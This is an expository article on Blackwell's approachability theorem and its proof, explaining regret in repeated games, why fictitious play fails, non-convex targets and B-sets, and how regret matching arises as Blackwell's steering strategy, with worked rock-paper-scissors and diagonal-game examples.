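# Blackwell's approachability theorem and the convergence of regret matching in games

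## Repeated games, mixed strategies and regret

David Blackwell's approachability theorem (1956) concerns a repeated game in which a player's payoff each round is a vector rather than a single number. It gives a condition under which the player can steer the long-run average payoff into a chosen set, whatever the opponent does. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching, a rule for choosing actions in a repeated game, in 2000. A player who follows it tallies, for each action, how much more that action would have earned so far than the actions actually played, and then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive tallies. Regret matching is Blackwell's strategy for the case where the vector payoff is each round's change in those tallies. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, credit it with a revolution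 in computer play of bluffing games, especially poker.

In rock-paper-scissors, two players each choose one of n = 3 *actions* at the same time. A win earns a *utility* of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is *zero-sum* because one player's gain is always the other's loss. The utility range L, the largest utility a player can get minus the smallest, is 1 − (−1) = 2. A player can also choose at random using a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over the n actions. Its *expected utility* is the average of the actions' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value v. One player has a mixed strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the other has one that concedes at most v on average. In rock-paper-scissors v is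 0, and either player can guarantee this average by playing each action with probability 1/3. In a *repeated game*, the players play the same game for T rounds, and each choice can depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

The minimax strategy is safe, but it can earn less than another strategy would against a particular opponent. Neller and Lanctot use an opponent who plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Against that opponent, paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round on average, while the minimax strategy earns 0. A player who knew the opponent's habits would do better than the value of the game. Regret measures how much better, without any assumption about those habits.

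### Measuring regret

In round t, the player commits to a mixed strategy x_t. The opponent then acts, possibly knowing x_t but not which action will be sampled from it. Afterwards the player learns the utility vector u_t, which lists the utility each action would have given in that round. If the opponent plays paper, then u_t = (−1, 0, 1), in the order rock, paper, scissors. The opponent can be one adversary, a group of players who coordinate, or something with no aims, such as the weather. The definitions don't depend on how the utility vectors arise, as long as the utilities stay within the range L.

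Write x_t · u_t for the expected utility of the strategy in round t. The *instantaneous regret* compares every action with it:

g_t = u_t − (x_t · u_t), with the same number subtracted from each entry.

The *cumulative regret vector* is the sum R_t = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_t, with one entry per action. The *external regret* after T rounds is the largest entry of R_T, which is how much more utility the player would have gained by playing the best single action in every round. Computer scientists often use losses where game theorists use utilities, which only flips the signs.

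Suppose that in round 1 the player leans towards rock, with x_1 = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and the opponent plays paper. The expected utility is 1/2 · (−1) + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 1 = −1/4. Subtracting this from each entry of u_1 = (−1, 0, 1) gives g_1 = (−3/4, 1/4, 5/4). Scissors would have earned 5/4 more than the strategy, paper 1/4 more, and rock 3/4 less. In round 2 the player mixes evenly and the opponent plays rock, so u_2 = (0, 1, −1), the expected utility is 0, and g_2 = (0, 1, −1). The cumulative regret vector is R_2 = (−3/4, 5/4, 1/4), so the external regret is 5/4 and the best single action in hindsight is paper. Playing paper in both rounds would have earned 0 + 1 = 1, which is 5/4 more than the −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 that the player's strategies earned.

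Neller and Lanctot measure regret slightly differently, against the action that the player drew. The two measures agree on average. In round 1, against paper, the player draws rock with probability 1/2, which gives regrets of (0, 1, 2), paper with probability 1/4, which gives (−1, 0, 1), and scissors with probability 1/4, which gives (−2, −1, 0). The weighted average of the three lists is again (−3/4, 1/4, 5/4). Using x_t instead of the drawn action removes the randomness of the draw from the regrets, which simplifies the proofs.

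### The no-regret demand

A player has *no regret* if, against every sequence of utility vectors, the external regret divided by T shrinks to zero or below as T grows. Total regret may keep growing if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It can also be negative, since a player who changes actions at the right moments can beat every fixed action.

The demand compares the player only with someone who never changes action. A player can meet some stronger demands, but not two natural ones. No player can guarantee a fixed average payoff against an arbitrary opponent because, as Perchet (2013) points out in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences*, the opponent might give a payoff of zero in every round. Nor can a player be sure of matching the best *sequence* of actions in hindsight. Blum and Mansour prove this in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*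 by having the opponent give utility 1 in each round to the action that the player is least likely to choose and 0 to all the others. With n actions, the least likely one has probability at most 1/n, so the player expects at most 1/n per round, while perfect foresight would have earned 1. With three actions, the expected shortfall is at least 2/3 in every round.

A player can achieve no regret against the best single action, and this is strong enough to be useful. In a zero-sum game, it recovers the minimax guarantee. The frequencies of the opponent's actions over T rounds form a mixed strategy, and against any mixed strategy some action earns at least the game's value v on average. The best single action would therefore have earned at least v per round, and a player with no regret does at least as well in the long run. Against Neller and Lanctot's biased opponent, the same player ends up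 with 0.1 a round without knowing the bias in advance. Blum and Mansour reverse the argument, using the existence of no-regret play to prove the minimax theorem.

James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, introduced the demand and showed how to meet it in a 1957 paper, "Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play". Few people noticed the paper, and in their interview with him, *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) suggest that its cryptic writing and notation were partly to blame. Computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s, and a strategy with no regret is now often called *Hannan-consistent*. Hannan had been an army weather forecaster in the Second World War, and sometimes forecast by searching old records for days like the current one and predicting whatever had followed them. He agreed with a suggestion that this was something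 like play against the past.

### Why following the best record fails

An obvious rule is to choose, in every round, the action that would have earned the most over the past rounds. Game theorists call this fictitious play, and computer scientists call it follow-the-leader. The chosen action also has the largest cumulative regret, because the player's own earnings contribute the same amount to every entry of R_t.

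In *Learning in Games*, Farina (2023) gives a sequence with two actions on which the rule does as badly as possible. The first utility vector is (0, 1/2), and the later ones alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The player breaks the tie in round 1 in favour of the first action.

| Round t | Utility vector u_t | Player's action | Utility earned | Cumulative regret vector R_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
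| 1 | (0, 1/2) | first | 0 | (0, 1/2) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | second | 0 | (1, 1/2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | first | 0 | (1, 3/2) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | second | 0 | (2, 3/2) |
| 5 | (0, 1) | first | 0 | (2, 5/2) |

Because of the half point in round 1, whichever action leads earns 0 in the next round, so the player earns 0 in every round. The external regret after T rounds is T/2, so the average regret stays at 1/2 however long the game lasts. A player who tossed a fair coin in each round would have an expected regret of 1/4 on this sequence, at every T. But coin-tossing does not keep regret low on every sequence. If the first action earned 1 in every round and the second earned 0, the coin-tosser's expected regret would be T/2.

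The sequence can arise in a simple game. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, show that fictitious play has the same weakness in a two-by-two coordination game where both players earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Every utility vector in that game is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and an opponent who keeps mismatching produces the alternation in the table. Hart and Mas-Colell attribute the weakness to a lack of continuity, since a tiny change in the record can move the player's whole weight from one action to the other.

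Blum and Mansour show that regret can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds T under any rule that puts probability 1 on one action in each round. An opponent who can predict the player's choice gives that action 0 and every other action 1, so the player earns nothing. At least one of the n actions was chosen at most T/n times, and always playing it would have earned at least T − T/n. *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences* (2013) contains the same argument for guessing the next symbol in a sequence. It also shows that following the leader does meet Hannan's requirement for some smooth ways of scoring a forecast. Games do not qualify because expected utility is linear in the mixed strategy, so the best choice can jump from one pure action to another when the record of past play changes slightly.

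Fictitious play does better when both players use it. Julia Robinson proved that in a zero-sum game their average results then converge to the value of the game. The no-regret condition is stricter because it must also hold against opponents who don't use fictitious play. To meet it, Hannan added a small random disturbance to the record of past payoffs before picking the leader, which makes the moment of switching harder to predict. Regret matching instead spreads the probability over all actions with positive regret.

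### Regret as a vector

A player who responds only to the largest regret, as in the table, will push it down while another rises. Some such trade-off is built into the definition, because the entries of g_t, weighted by the player's own probabilities, always sum to zero. In round 1 of the rock-paper-scissors example, 1/2 · (−3/4) + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/4 · 5/4 = 0. The player has to control all n regrets at once, since the no-regret condition requires that no entry of R_T/T stay above zero in the long run.

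R_T/T is the average of g_1, …, g_T, and each g_t depends on the player's choice x_t and the opponent's choice u_t, so g_t is a payoff with n entries in a repeated game. Hart and Mas-Colell state that a no-regret strategy exists if and only if the player can make the average of these vector payoffs approach the *nonpositive orthant*, the set of vectors with no positive entry. Blackwell had solved this kind of problem in his 1956 paper "An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs." Perchet credits Blackwell with first noticing the link between regret and approachability, and adds that the idea already appears at the end of Hannan's 1957 paper. Hannan recalled, in his interview with Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, that he had not seen that approachability applied until Blackwell told him.

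To approach a set means that the distance to it shrinks to zero. The distance from a point to a set is the length of the shortest straight line between them, and the line meets the set at the *nearest point*. Replacing every positive entry of a vector by 0 gives its nearest point in the nonpositive orthant. After the two rounds of rock-paper-scissors above, the average regret vector is R_2/2 = (−3/8, 5/8, 1/8). Its nearest point is (−3/8, 0, 0), and its distance from the orthant is the square root of (5/8)² + (1/8)², about 0.64. The largest average regret, 5/8 = 0.625, is slightly smaller. Farina proves that the largest average regret, when positive, never exceeds the distance, so a player who drives the distance to zero has no regret.

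With two actions, the average regrets can be plotted on a plane, with the first action's regret on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The target is the lower left quadrant, including its edges. If the average regrets are (0.3, 0.4), the nearest point of the target is the origin, 0.5 away. The line through the origin perpendicular to the segment joining these two points divides the plane in two. Each side, together with the line, is a *half-space* (in three dimensions the boundary is a flat plane). The half-space below the line consists of the points (a, b) with 0.3a + 0.4b ≤ 0. It contains the whole target but not (0.3, 0.4). It also contains points outside the target, such as (1, −1), where the first action has a regret of 1. Blackwell's condition concerns whether the player can keep each round's expected payoff inside half-spaces of this kind.

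## Blackwell's theorem and its proof

By the minimax theorem, moving second gives no advantage. If the player has a reply to each opponent strategy that earns at least c on average, then the player also has a single strategy that earns at least c on average against all of them. Blackwell looked for a counterpart in games with vector payoffs. Vectors can't always be ranked, because one can be better in its first entry and worse in its second, so the player instead aims for a *target set* S of acceptable payoffs, such as the nonpositive orthant in the case of regret.

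The obvious counterpart fails, because a player can have a reply that lands in S for every strategy of the opponent and still have no single strategy that lands in S against all of them. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example in which the player chooses a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent chooses a number y between 0 and 1, and the payoff is (x, y). These numbers could be the probabilities with which the two sides play the first of two actions. The target S is the diagonal of the unit square, where x = y. The player can reach the diagonal against any given y by choosing x = y, but no single x reaches it against every y. If the player commits to x = 0.3, for example, an opponent who picks y = 1 makes the payoff (0.3, 1). The safest choice is x = 1/2, and even then the opponent can make the two entries differ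 by 1/2.

When the game is repeated, the player can bring the average payoff close to the diagonal by starting with x_1 = 0 and then copying the opponent's previous choice, as Rigollet and Forrow (2015) show in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*. Over T rounds, the player's choices sum to y_1 + … + y_{T−1}, and the opponent's sum to y_1 + … + y_T. The two entries of the average payoff therefore differ by y_T/T, which is at most 1/T. Individual payoffs can still stay far from the diagonal. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, the payoffs from round 2 on alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0), while their average tends to (1/2, 1/2).

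Blackwell proved that the player can make the average payoff approach any closed convex target, provided that for each mixed strategy of the opponent the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the target. The player usually needs a less obvious strategy than copying, and Blackwell's proof gives one.

### Three equivalent conditions

Let f(x, y) be the expected vector payoff when the player uses mixed strategy x and the opponent uses mixed strategy y. It is linear in each strategy, so an even mix of two strategies gives the midpoint of their payoffs. Write f_t for the payoff in round t and a_t for the average of f_1, …, f_t. The target S is *closed*, meaning it contains its boundary, and *convex*, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. S is *approachable* if the player has a strategy that makes the distance from a_t to S shrink to zero against any opponent.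 Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) point out in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* that Blackwell's definition also requires the distance to shrink at a rate that doesn't depend on the opponent.

A half-space is the set of points z with w · z ≤ c, for some nonzero vector w and number c, where w · z is the sum of the products of matching entries. A player *forces* a half-space by playing a strategy x for which f(x, y) lies in the half-space for every y. By Blackwell's theorem, each of the following conditions holds if and only if the closed convex set S is approachable.

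- *Half-space condition*: the player can force every half-space that contains S.
- *Support-function inequality*: for every direction w, the player has a strategy x with w · f(x, y) ≤ h_S(w) for every y. The number h_S(w), the *support function* of S, is the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound) of w · s over the points s in S.
- *Reply condition*: for every y, the player has a strategy x with f(x, y) in S.

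Hart and Mas-Colell use the support-function inequality, which is the half-space condition in algebraic form. A half-space w · z ≤ c contains S exactly when c ≥ h_S(w). A strategy that forces the tightest of these half-spaces, with c = h_S(w), also forces the looser ones, so the player needs only one forcing strategy per direction. If S is unbounded in direction w, then h_S(w) is infinite, no half-space of this form contains S, and the inequality holds automatically.

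When the target set is the diagonal, two directions matter. For w = (1, −1), the support function is 0, so the player needs x − y ≤ 0 for every y, which x = 0 achieves. For w = (−1, 1), the player needs y − x ≤ 0 for every y, which x = 1 achieves. The player can force the payoff into either half-space, but needs a different strategy for each, and the payoff is on the diagonal only if it is in both. One-shot games have this difficulty in general, because a closed convex set is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, and the player may need a different strategy for each.

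*Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (Telgarsky, 2011) describes the difficulty as a third player, who chooses the direction in which to measure how far the payoff lies outside S. In a single round, this third player in effect works with the opponent. When S is the diagonal, the two together choose the larger of x − y and y − x, which is the gap |x − y|. If the player moves first, the opponent and the third player can make the gap at least 1/2, but if the opponent moves first, the player can make it 0. The order matters because the gap is not linear in y, so the minimax theorem does not apply. In a repeated game, the player knows the average payoff so far, and therefore the direction w to correct, before choosing the next strategy. With w fixed, w · f(x, y) is linear in each player's strategy, so the minimax theorem applies.

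*Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* (Kroer, 2020) considers a zero-sum game with scalar payoffs and value v, in which the player wants to pay as little as possible. The player can approach the set of payments up to c if and only if c is at least v, and in that case one strategy forces the set in every round, so repetition doesn't help. Approaching and forcing are also equivalent for a half-space in any number of dimensions, because only the scalar w · f(x, y) matters. Repetition helps only when different half-spaces containing S require different strategies.

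Abernethy and colleagues describe the reply condition as essentially a corollary of the theorem about half-spaces that people usually attribute to Blackwell. The corollary is as old as the theorem. Melvin Katz, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Blackwell, submitted *Infinitely Repeatable Games* in 1959. The paper includes the reply condition for closed convex sets and cites Blackwell's 1956 paper for the proof.

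### Why the conditions are equivalent

Suppose the reply condition holds, and take any half-space w · z ≤ c that contains S. Consider a one-round zero-sum game in which the player's loss is w · f(x, y). For every y, the player has a reply whose vector payoff lies in S and therefore in the half-space, so the loss is at most c. By the minimax theorem, the player also has one strategy that keeps the loss at most c against every y, and this strategy forces the half-space.

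For the other direction, suppose the reply condition fails, so the opponent has a strategy y_0 for which f(x, y_0) lies outside S for every x. The payoffs f(x, y_0) over all x form a closed, bounded and convex set U that does not meet S. Since S is also closed and convex, some half-space contains S and misses U. The player can't force the payoff into this half-space, because every x gives a payoff in U against y_0.

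Approachability therefore implies the reply condition. If y_0 has no reply, the opponent can play y_0 in every round. The average payoff is then f(x̄, y_0), where x̄ is the average of the player's strategies, so it always lies in U. The sets U and S are a positive distance apart, so the average payoff always stays at least that far from S. Perchet draws the stronger conclusion from this argument that a closed convex set is always either approachable or *excludable*, meaning that the opponent can keep the average payoff at least some fixed distance away from it in the long run.

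Lecture notes from the Hebrew University derive the half-space condition directly from approachability. Suppose the half-space w · z ≤ c contains S, where w has length 1. If the average payoff comes within ε of S, then the average of w · f_t over the rounds is at most c + ε. If the player could not force this half-space, the minimax theorem would give the opponent a single strategy that made w · f_t exceed c by a fixed amount in every round. This contradicts the bound c + ε when ε is smaller than that amount.

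The minimax theorem requires a payoff that is linear in both strategies, or that satisfies a suitable generalisation of linearity. Mixed strategies make the payoff linear, and without them the reply condition is too weak. Suppose each side must choose heads or tails outright, and the payoff is 0 if the choices match and 1 if they differ. The target is the set of numbers up to 1/2. The player can reply to each choice by matching it, but an opponent who knows the player's choice can mismatch it in every round and keep the average at 1. If the player may toss a coin, the expected payoff is 1/2 in every round and the player forces the target. Telgarsky proves that conditions on forcing half-spaces still characterise approachable sets when the minimax theorem fails, with a small allowance for games where the player can only come close to forcing.

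### Steering the average payoff

We still need to show that the half-space condition implies approachability. Blackwell proved this by constructing a strategy. The player starts with any x_1 and does the following after each round t:

1. Compute the average payoff a_t. If it lies in S, play any strategy in round t + 1.
2. Otherwise, find the nearest point of S to the average, s_t.
3. Let w_t = a_t − s_t, the vector that points from S to the average. Take the half-space of points z with w_t · (z − s_t) ≤ 0. Its boundary passes through s_t at a right angle to w_t.
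4. In round t + 1, play a strategy that forces this half-space.

The half-space condition guarantees that the player can carry out step 4 only if the half-space contains S, and this is where the proof uses convexity. Suppose that some point s of S lay on the wrong side, so that w_t · (s − s_t) > 0. The segment from s_t to s would lie inside S. A short step along it, to s_t + e(s − s_t) for a small positive e, would lead to a point whose squared distance from a_t is

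|w_t|² − 2e w_t · (s − s_t) + e² |s − s_t|²,

where |z| is the length of the vector z. For small enough e, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the total is less than |w_t|². The new point would then be closer to the average than s_t, although s_t is the nearest point. So S lies entirely in the half-space.

To find the strategy in step 4, the player solves an ordinary zero-sum game in which the payment is w_t · f(x, y). Perchet notes that when both sides have finitely many actions, this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber and Massalha, 2025) studies games where this step is too hard, for instance because each action is a route through a large network. When the target set is the nonpositive orthant, a formula replaces the linear program.

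For the diagonal, Blackwell's strategy is simple. If the first entry of the average is smaller than the second, the player plays x = 1, which forces the payoff into the half-space where the first entry is at least as large as the second. If the first entry is larger, the player plays x = 0. The table shows five rounds of this strategy against an opponent who chooses 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5.

| Round t | Player x_t | Opponent y_t | Average payoff a_t | Distance d_t to the diagonal |
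|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | (0.67, 0.77) | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | (0.75, 0.6) | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.58) | 0.01 |

In round 4 the player overshoots, and the distance grows. Forcing the half-space keeps the new payoff off the wrong side of the boundary, but the payoff can still land far away on the correct side. The proof must show that the effect of such overshoots on the distance vanishes as the rounds accumulate.

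### The distance recursion

Let d_t be the distance from the average a_t to S, which is the length of w_t. Let D be a number that is at least as large as the distance from any payoff to any nearest point s_t that can arise. The average changes from round to round according to

a_{t+1} = (t a_t + f_{t+1}) / (t + 1).

Subtracting s_t from both sides gives

a_{t+1} − s_t = [t (a_t − s_t) + (f_{t+1} − s_t)] / (t + 1).

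The point s_t belongs to S, so the distance from a_{t+1} to S is at most the distance from a_{t+1} to s_t. Multiplying by t + 1, squaring, and expanding the square on the right gives

(t + 1)² d_{t+1}² ≤ t² d_t² + |f_{t+1} − s_t|² + 2t w_t · (f_{t+1} − s_t).

The player forced the half-space in step 4, so the payoff f_{t+1} lies in it and w_t · (f_{t+1} − s_t) is at most 0. The last term can only help, and the proof drops it. Because payoffs are bounded, the middle term is at most D². This leaves the recursion

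(t + 1)² d_{t+1}² ≤ t² d_t² + D².

If the average already lies in S, then w_t is zero, so the last term vanishes and the same recursion holds whatever the player plays.

Each round therefore adds at most D² to t² d_t². After the first round this quantity is d_1², which is at most D², and after T rounds T² d_T² is at most T D². Dividing by T² and taking the square root gives

d_T ≤ D/√T.

The right-hand side shrinks to zero and does not depend on the opponent's play, so S is approachable, which completes the proof. The bound also gives a rate of convergence. If all payoffs and the target lie within distance 1 of the origin, then D can be 2, as in MIT's *Approachability in Two-Player Games*, and the average comes within 0.01 of the target after at most (2/0.01)² = 40,000 rounds. Garber and Massalha call the rate 1/√T optimal, meaning that no strategy can improve on it in every game.

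The recursion resembles Pythagoras's theorem. The vector t w_t measures how far the sum of all payoffs is from where the player wants it, and each round adds a step of length at most D. When the half-space condition holds, the step is at a right angle to t w_t or points partly back towards the target. In the worst case every step is at a right angle and the squared lengths add, so the length after T rounds is at most D√T. Without forcing, every step could point directly away from the target. The length could then reach DT, and the average could stay a distance D from the target however long the game lasted.

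Rearranging the recursion shows that d_{t+1} is smaller than d_t whenever d_t is greater than D/√(2t + 1). Below that threshold the distance may rise, as it did in round 4 of the table. The bound D/√T can be much larger than the actual distance. In the diagonal game D is √2, so the bound after five rounds is 0.63, while the actual distance was 0.01. Under Blackwell's strategy the two sums of choices in that game never differ by more than 1. When the player's sum is behind, the player plays 1, which the opponent can't exceed, so the player gains between 0 and 1 on the opponent. When it is ahead, the player plays 0, and the opponent gains between 0 and 1. The distance after T rounds is therefore at most 1/(T√2), much less than the bound of √2/√T.

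### What the proof requires

The target S need not be bounded, so the theorem covers the nonpositive orthant. Let s_0 be any point in S. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so s_t is no farther from s_0 than a_t is. If every payoff lies within distance M of s_0, then so does every average and every nearest point, and D = 2M works. Perchet also allows unbounded targets, by replacing S with the part of it that lies in the convex hull of the payoffs, the smallest convex set containing them. Every average of payoffs lies in the hull, so this replacement removes no point of S that the player's average could reach.

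Approachability can fail when payoffs grow without limit. Suppose that in the diagonal game the payoff of round t is t times (x_t, y_t). After the player commits to x_T, the opponent can choose y_T = 0 or y_T = 1. The second entries of the two resulting totals differ by T, so at least one choice leaves a gap of T/2 or more between the two entries of the total. The opponent can therefore keep the gap in the average at 1/2 or more in every round, whatever strategy the player uses. Slower growth can be harmless. If D_t bounds the distance |f_t − s_{t−1}| in round t, and D_1 bounds the distance after the first round, the same proof gives d_T² ≤ (D_1² + … + D_T²)/T². This bound shrinks to zero as long as the payoffs grow more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds.

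The proof uses the linearity of payoffs to turn the reply condition into a forcing strategy for each half-space, but not in the recursion. It places no limit on the number of actions, and Perchet points out that the strategy depends only on the sequence of payoffs. The player therefore needn't see the opponent's actions, but does need some information that depends on them. Katz proved that if the player learns nothing about the opponent's past choices, a closed set is approachable only if a single mixed strategy forces it outright. When the target set is the diagonal, a player without feedback can't copy the opponent or compute the average, so any plan will fail against either an opponent who always plays 0 or one who always plays 1.

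The proof uses expected payoffs. When players draw actions at random, the actual payoffs vary around those expectations, but *A Note on Approachability in a Two-person Game* (Sackrowitz, 1972) extends a result of Hou and proves that the class of approachable sets depends only on the mean payoffs whenever those means exist.

Blackwell's strategy needs a forcing strategy for every half-space it meets, but the player can use it without first checking that S is approachable. Perchet reports a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that this check is NP-hard even when S is a single point, so no known method does it quickly for all large games. If S is not approachable, let δ be the greatest distance from S at which the opponent can keep the payoff in one round when the player knows y before choosing x. Perchet shows that if the player chooses x in each round to minimise the largest possible w_t · f(x,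 y), the average payoff still comes within δ of S in the limit, at a rate of order 1/√T.

The set of all points within δ of S is convex and closed, and it meets the reply condition by the choice of δ, so it is approachable. For an average outside this larger set, the nearest points of the two sets lie on the same line through the average. The vector w_t therefore has the same direction for both sets, and the player uses the same strategy without having to compute δ.

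### Targets that are not convex

If S is not convex, the reply condition is not sufficient for approachability. In the earlier game with payoff (x, y), let the target consist of two vertical segments, one from (0, 0) to (0, 1/2) and the other from (1, 1/2) to (1, 1). The player can reply to any y, with x = 0 if y is at most 1/2 and x = 1 otherwise. Every half-space that contains both segments also contains their convex hull, which meets the reply condition, so the player can force each of these half-spaces. Yet the target is not approachable. If the opponent always plays 1 minus the player's previous number, the two entries of the average add up to 1, to within 1/T. Every point of the unit square whose entries add up to 1 is at least 0.35 away from both segments.

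The steering strategy fails at the forcing step. Suppose the average is (0.25, 0.75). The nearest point of the target is (0, 0.5), and the half-space through it contains the points whose entries add up to at most 1/2. The right-hand segment lies outside this half-space, which could not happen if the target were convex. The player can't force the half-space, since an opponent who plays y = 1 makes the payoff's entries add up to at least 1.

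Blackwell's 1956 paper gives a condition that also covers nonconvex sets. For every point z outside a closed set S, there must be a nearest point s in S and a strategy x that forces the expected payoff into a certain half-space. The boundary of this half-space passes through s perpendicular to z − s, and z lies outside it. A closed set with this property is now called a *B-set*. The distance recursion uses no other property of S, so every B-set is approachable, and the D/√T bound still holds if the payoffs and S are bounded. For convex sets, the condition reduces to the half-space condition, because the half-space at the nearest point always contains S.

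A set can be approachable without being a B-set. One example is the diagonal of the unit square together with the corner (1, 0). The player can approach this set by approaching the diagonal, which is a B-set. But the corner is the set's nearest point to (0.9, 0.1), and the corresponding half-space in Blackwell's condition meets the unit square only at the corner. The player can't force the payoff into that half-space, so the enlarged set is not a B-set.

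Spinat (2002), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Approachability*, proved that a closed set S is approachable if and only if it contains a B-set. Perchet sketches the proof. Among the closed and bounded approachable subsets of S, take a minimal one, meaning one with no smaller approachable subset. If it were not a B-set, Blackwell's condition would fail at some point e on its boundary. The opponent would then have a strategy that pushes the average away from the set whenever the average comes near e. A player who succeeds in approaching the set must therefore keep the average away from e in the long run, and so could approach the set with a neighbourhood of e removed. This contradicts minimality. The proof shows that a B-set exists but does not give a way to find it. Telgarsky credits the result, which Spinat rediscovered, to a 1971 paper by Hou.

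Every convex set is either approachable or excludable, but Blackwell already knew of non-convex sets that are neither. One example is in the game with payoff (x, xy), where x and y are again numbers between 0 and 1. The target consists of the segment from (1/2, 0) to (1/2, 1/4) and the segment from (1, 1/4) to (1, 1).

A player who knows that the game will end after an even number of rounds T can bring the average exactly into the target. The player plays x = 1 for the first T/2 rounds, after which the second entry of the average equals the average of the opponent's choices. If this entry is at most 1/2, the player switches to x = 0 for the remaining rounds, and the final average has first entry 1/2 and second entry at most 1/4. If it is greater than 1/2, the player continues with x = 1, and the final average has first entry 1 and second entry greater than 1/4. The opponent therefore can't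 keep the average away from the target in all late rounds, so the target is not excludable.

But the player can't stay near the target indefinitely. Late in the game each round barely moves the average, so an average that stays close to the target can't cross the gap between the two segments. The opponent can wait to see which segment the average has settled near, then force it away. To stay near the right-hand segment, the player must keep x close to 1 on average, and an opponent who plays y = 0 drives the second entry toward 0. To stay near the left-hand segment, the player must keep the first entry close to 1/2, and an opponent who plays y = 1 raises the second entry toward 1/2, well above 1/4.

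Blackwell therefore defined a weaker property. A set is *weakly approachable* if, in every sufficiently long game of known length, the player has a strategy for that length that brings the average payoff close to the set by the final round. *Weakly excludable* is the corresponding property for the opponent. Vieille (1992), in *Weak Approachability*, proved that every set is one or the other, using results on differential games, which are played in continuous time over a fixed span. Telgarsky keeps the game's length unlimited and weakens only the opponent's goal. When the minimax theorem holds, every closed set is either approachable or *avoidable*, which means that the opponent can push the average payoff a fixed distance away from it at arbitrarily late rounds, though the average may come back toward the set in between.

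## Why regret matching is Blackwell's strategy

In the vector game for regret, the player chooses a mixed strategy x in each round, the opponent chooses a utility vector u whose entries lie in a fixed interval of length L, and the payoff is the instantaneous regret

g(x, u) = u − (x · u).

This game meets the requirements of Blackwell's theorem with the nonpositive orthant as the target. An even mix of two strategies gives the midpoint of their regret vectors, and so does an even mix of two utility vectors. Each entry of g lies between −L and L, so payoffs are bounded. The orthant is closed and convex.

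The distance from the average payoff R_T/T to the orthant is the square root of the sum of the squares of the average's positive entries. That sum includes the square of the largest entry when it is positive, so the largest average regret never exceeds the distance. When the largest average regret is positive, the distance is also at most √n times that regret, because the sum has at most n terms and none exceeds the square of the largest. A player with no regret therefore also drives the distance to zero.

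Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, proves the first of these bounds in a form that also covers comparisons with a fixed mixed strategy x̂. The regret for not always playing x̂ is x̂ · R_T, a weighted average of the entries of R_T. Let s be the point of the orthant nearest to R_T/T. No entry of s is positive, so x̂ · s ≤ 0, and subtracting s can only raise the average regret:

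x̂ · R_T/T ≤ x̂ · (R_T/T − s).

The right-hand side is at most the length of x̂ times the distance, and a mixed strategy never has length greater than 1.

### Why the orthant is approachable

For any utility vector u, the player can reply with an action that has the highest utility. Then x · u is the largest entry of u. Each entry of g is some action's utility minus that maximum, so no entry is positive and g lies in the orthant. If u = (−1, 0, 1) in rock-paper-scissors, the reply is scissors and g = (−2, −1, 0). The reply condition therefore holds, and the orthant is approachable. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) verifies the condition in the same way.

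This proves that a no-regret strategy exists but doesn't give one, because the reply depends on a utility vector that the player sees only after committing to x. When the target was the diagonal, the player could copy the opponent's previous choice. The corresponding strategy for regret, choosing the best action for the previous round's utility vector, fails. If the utility vectors alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), this player earns 0 in every round after the first, while either fixed action earns an average of 1/2 per round. Choosing the best action for the average of all past utility vectors is fictitious play, which fails against the same kind of sequence. The player needs the steering strategy from Blackwell's proof instead.

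### From the nearest point to the rule

The positive part R_t⁺ is R_t with its negative entries replaced by 0. Replacing the positive entries of the average payoff R_t/t with 0 gives s_t, the nearest point in the orthant, so the vector from s_t to R_t/t is w_t = R_t⁺/t.

In every position, either s_t or w_t has a zero, so w_t · s_t = 0. The half-space that the player must force, w_t · (z − s_t) ≤ 0, simplifies to w_t · z ≤ 0, and multiplying by t gives

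R_t⁺ · z ≤ 0.

Its boundary always passes through the origin. The player needs a strategy x for which R_t⁺ · g(x, u) ≤ 0, whatever u the opponent chooses.

Suppose R_t has at least one positive entry. Let P be the sum of the entries of R_t⁺, and let p = R_t⁺/P. Expanding the product gives

R_t⁺ · g(x, u) = R_t⁺ · u − (x · u) P = P (p − x) · u.

If x = p, this is 0 for every u. If x is anything else, the opponent can choose a u that points in the direction of p − x, and the product is positive. The opponent may have to shrink that vector and add a constant to fit it into the permitted interval. Shrinking it leaves the sign unchanged, and the constant has no effect, because the entries of p and of x both sum to 1. So the only strategy that forces the half-space is

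x_{t+1} = R_t⁺ / P,

which plays each action with probability proportional to the positive part of its cumulative regret. This is regret matching.

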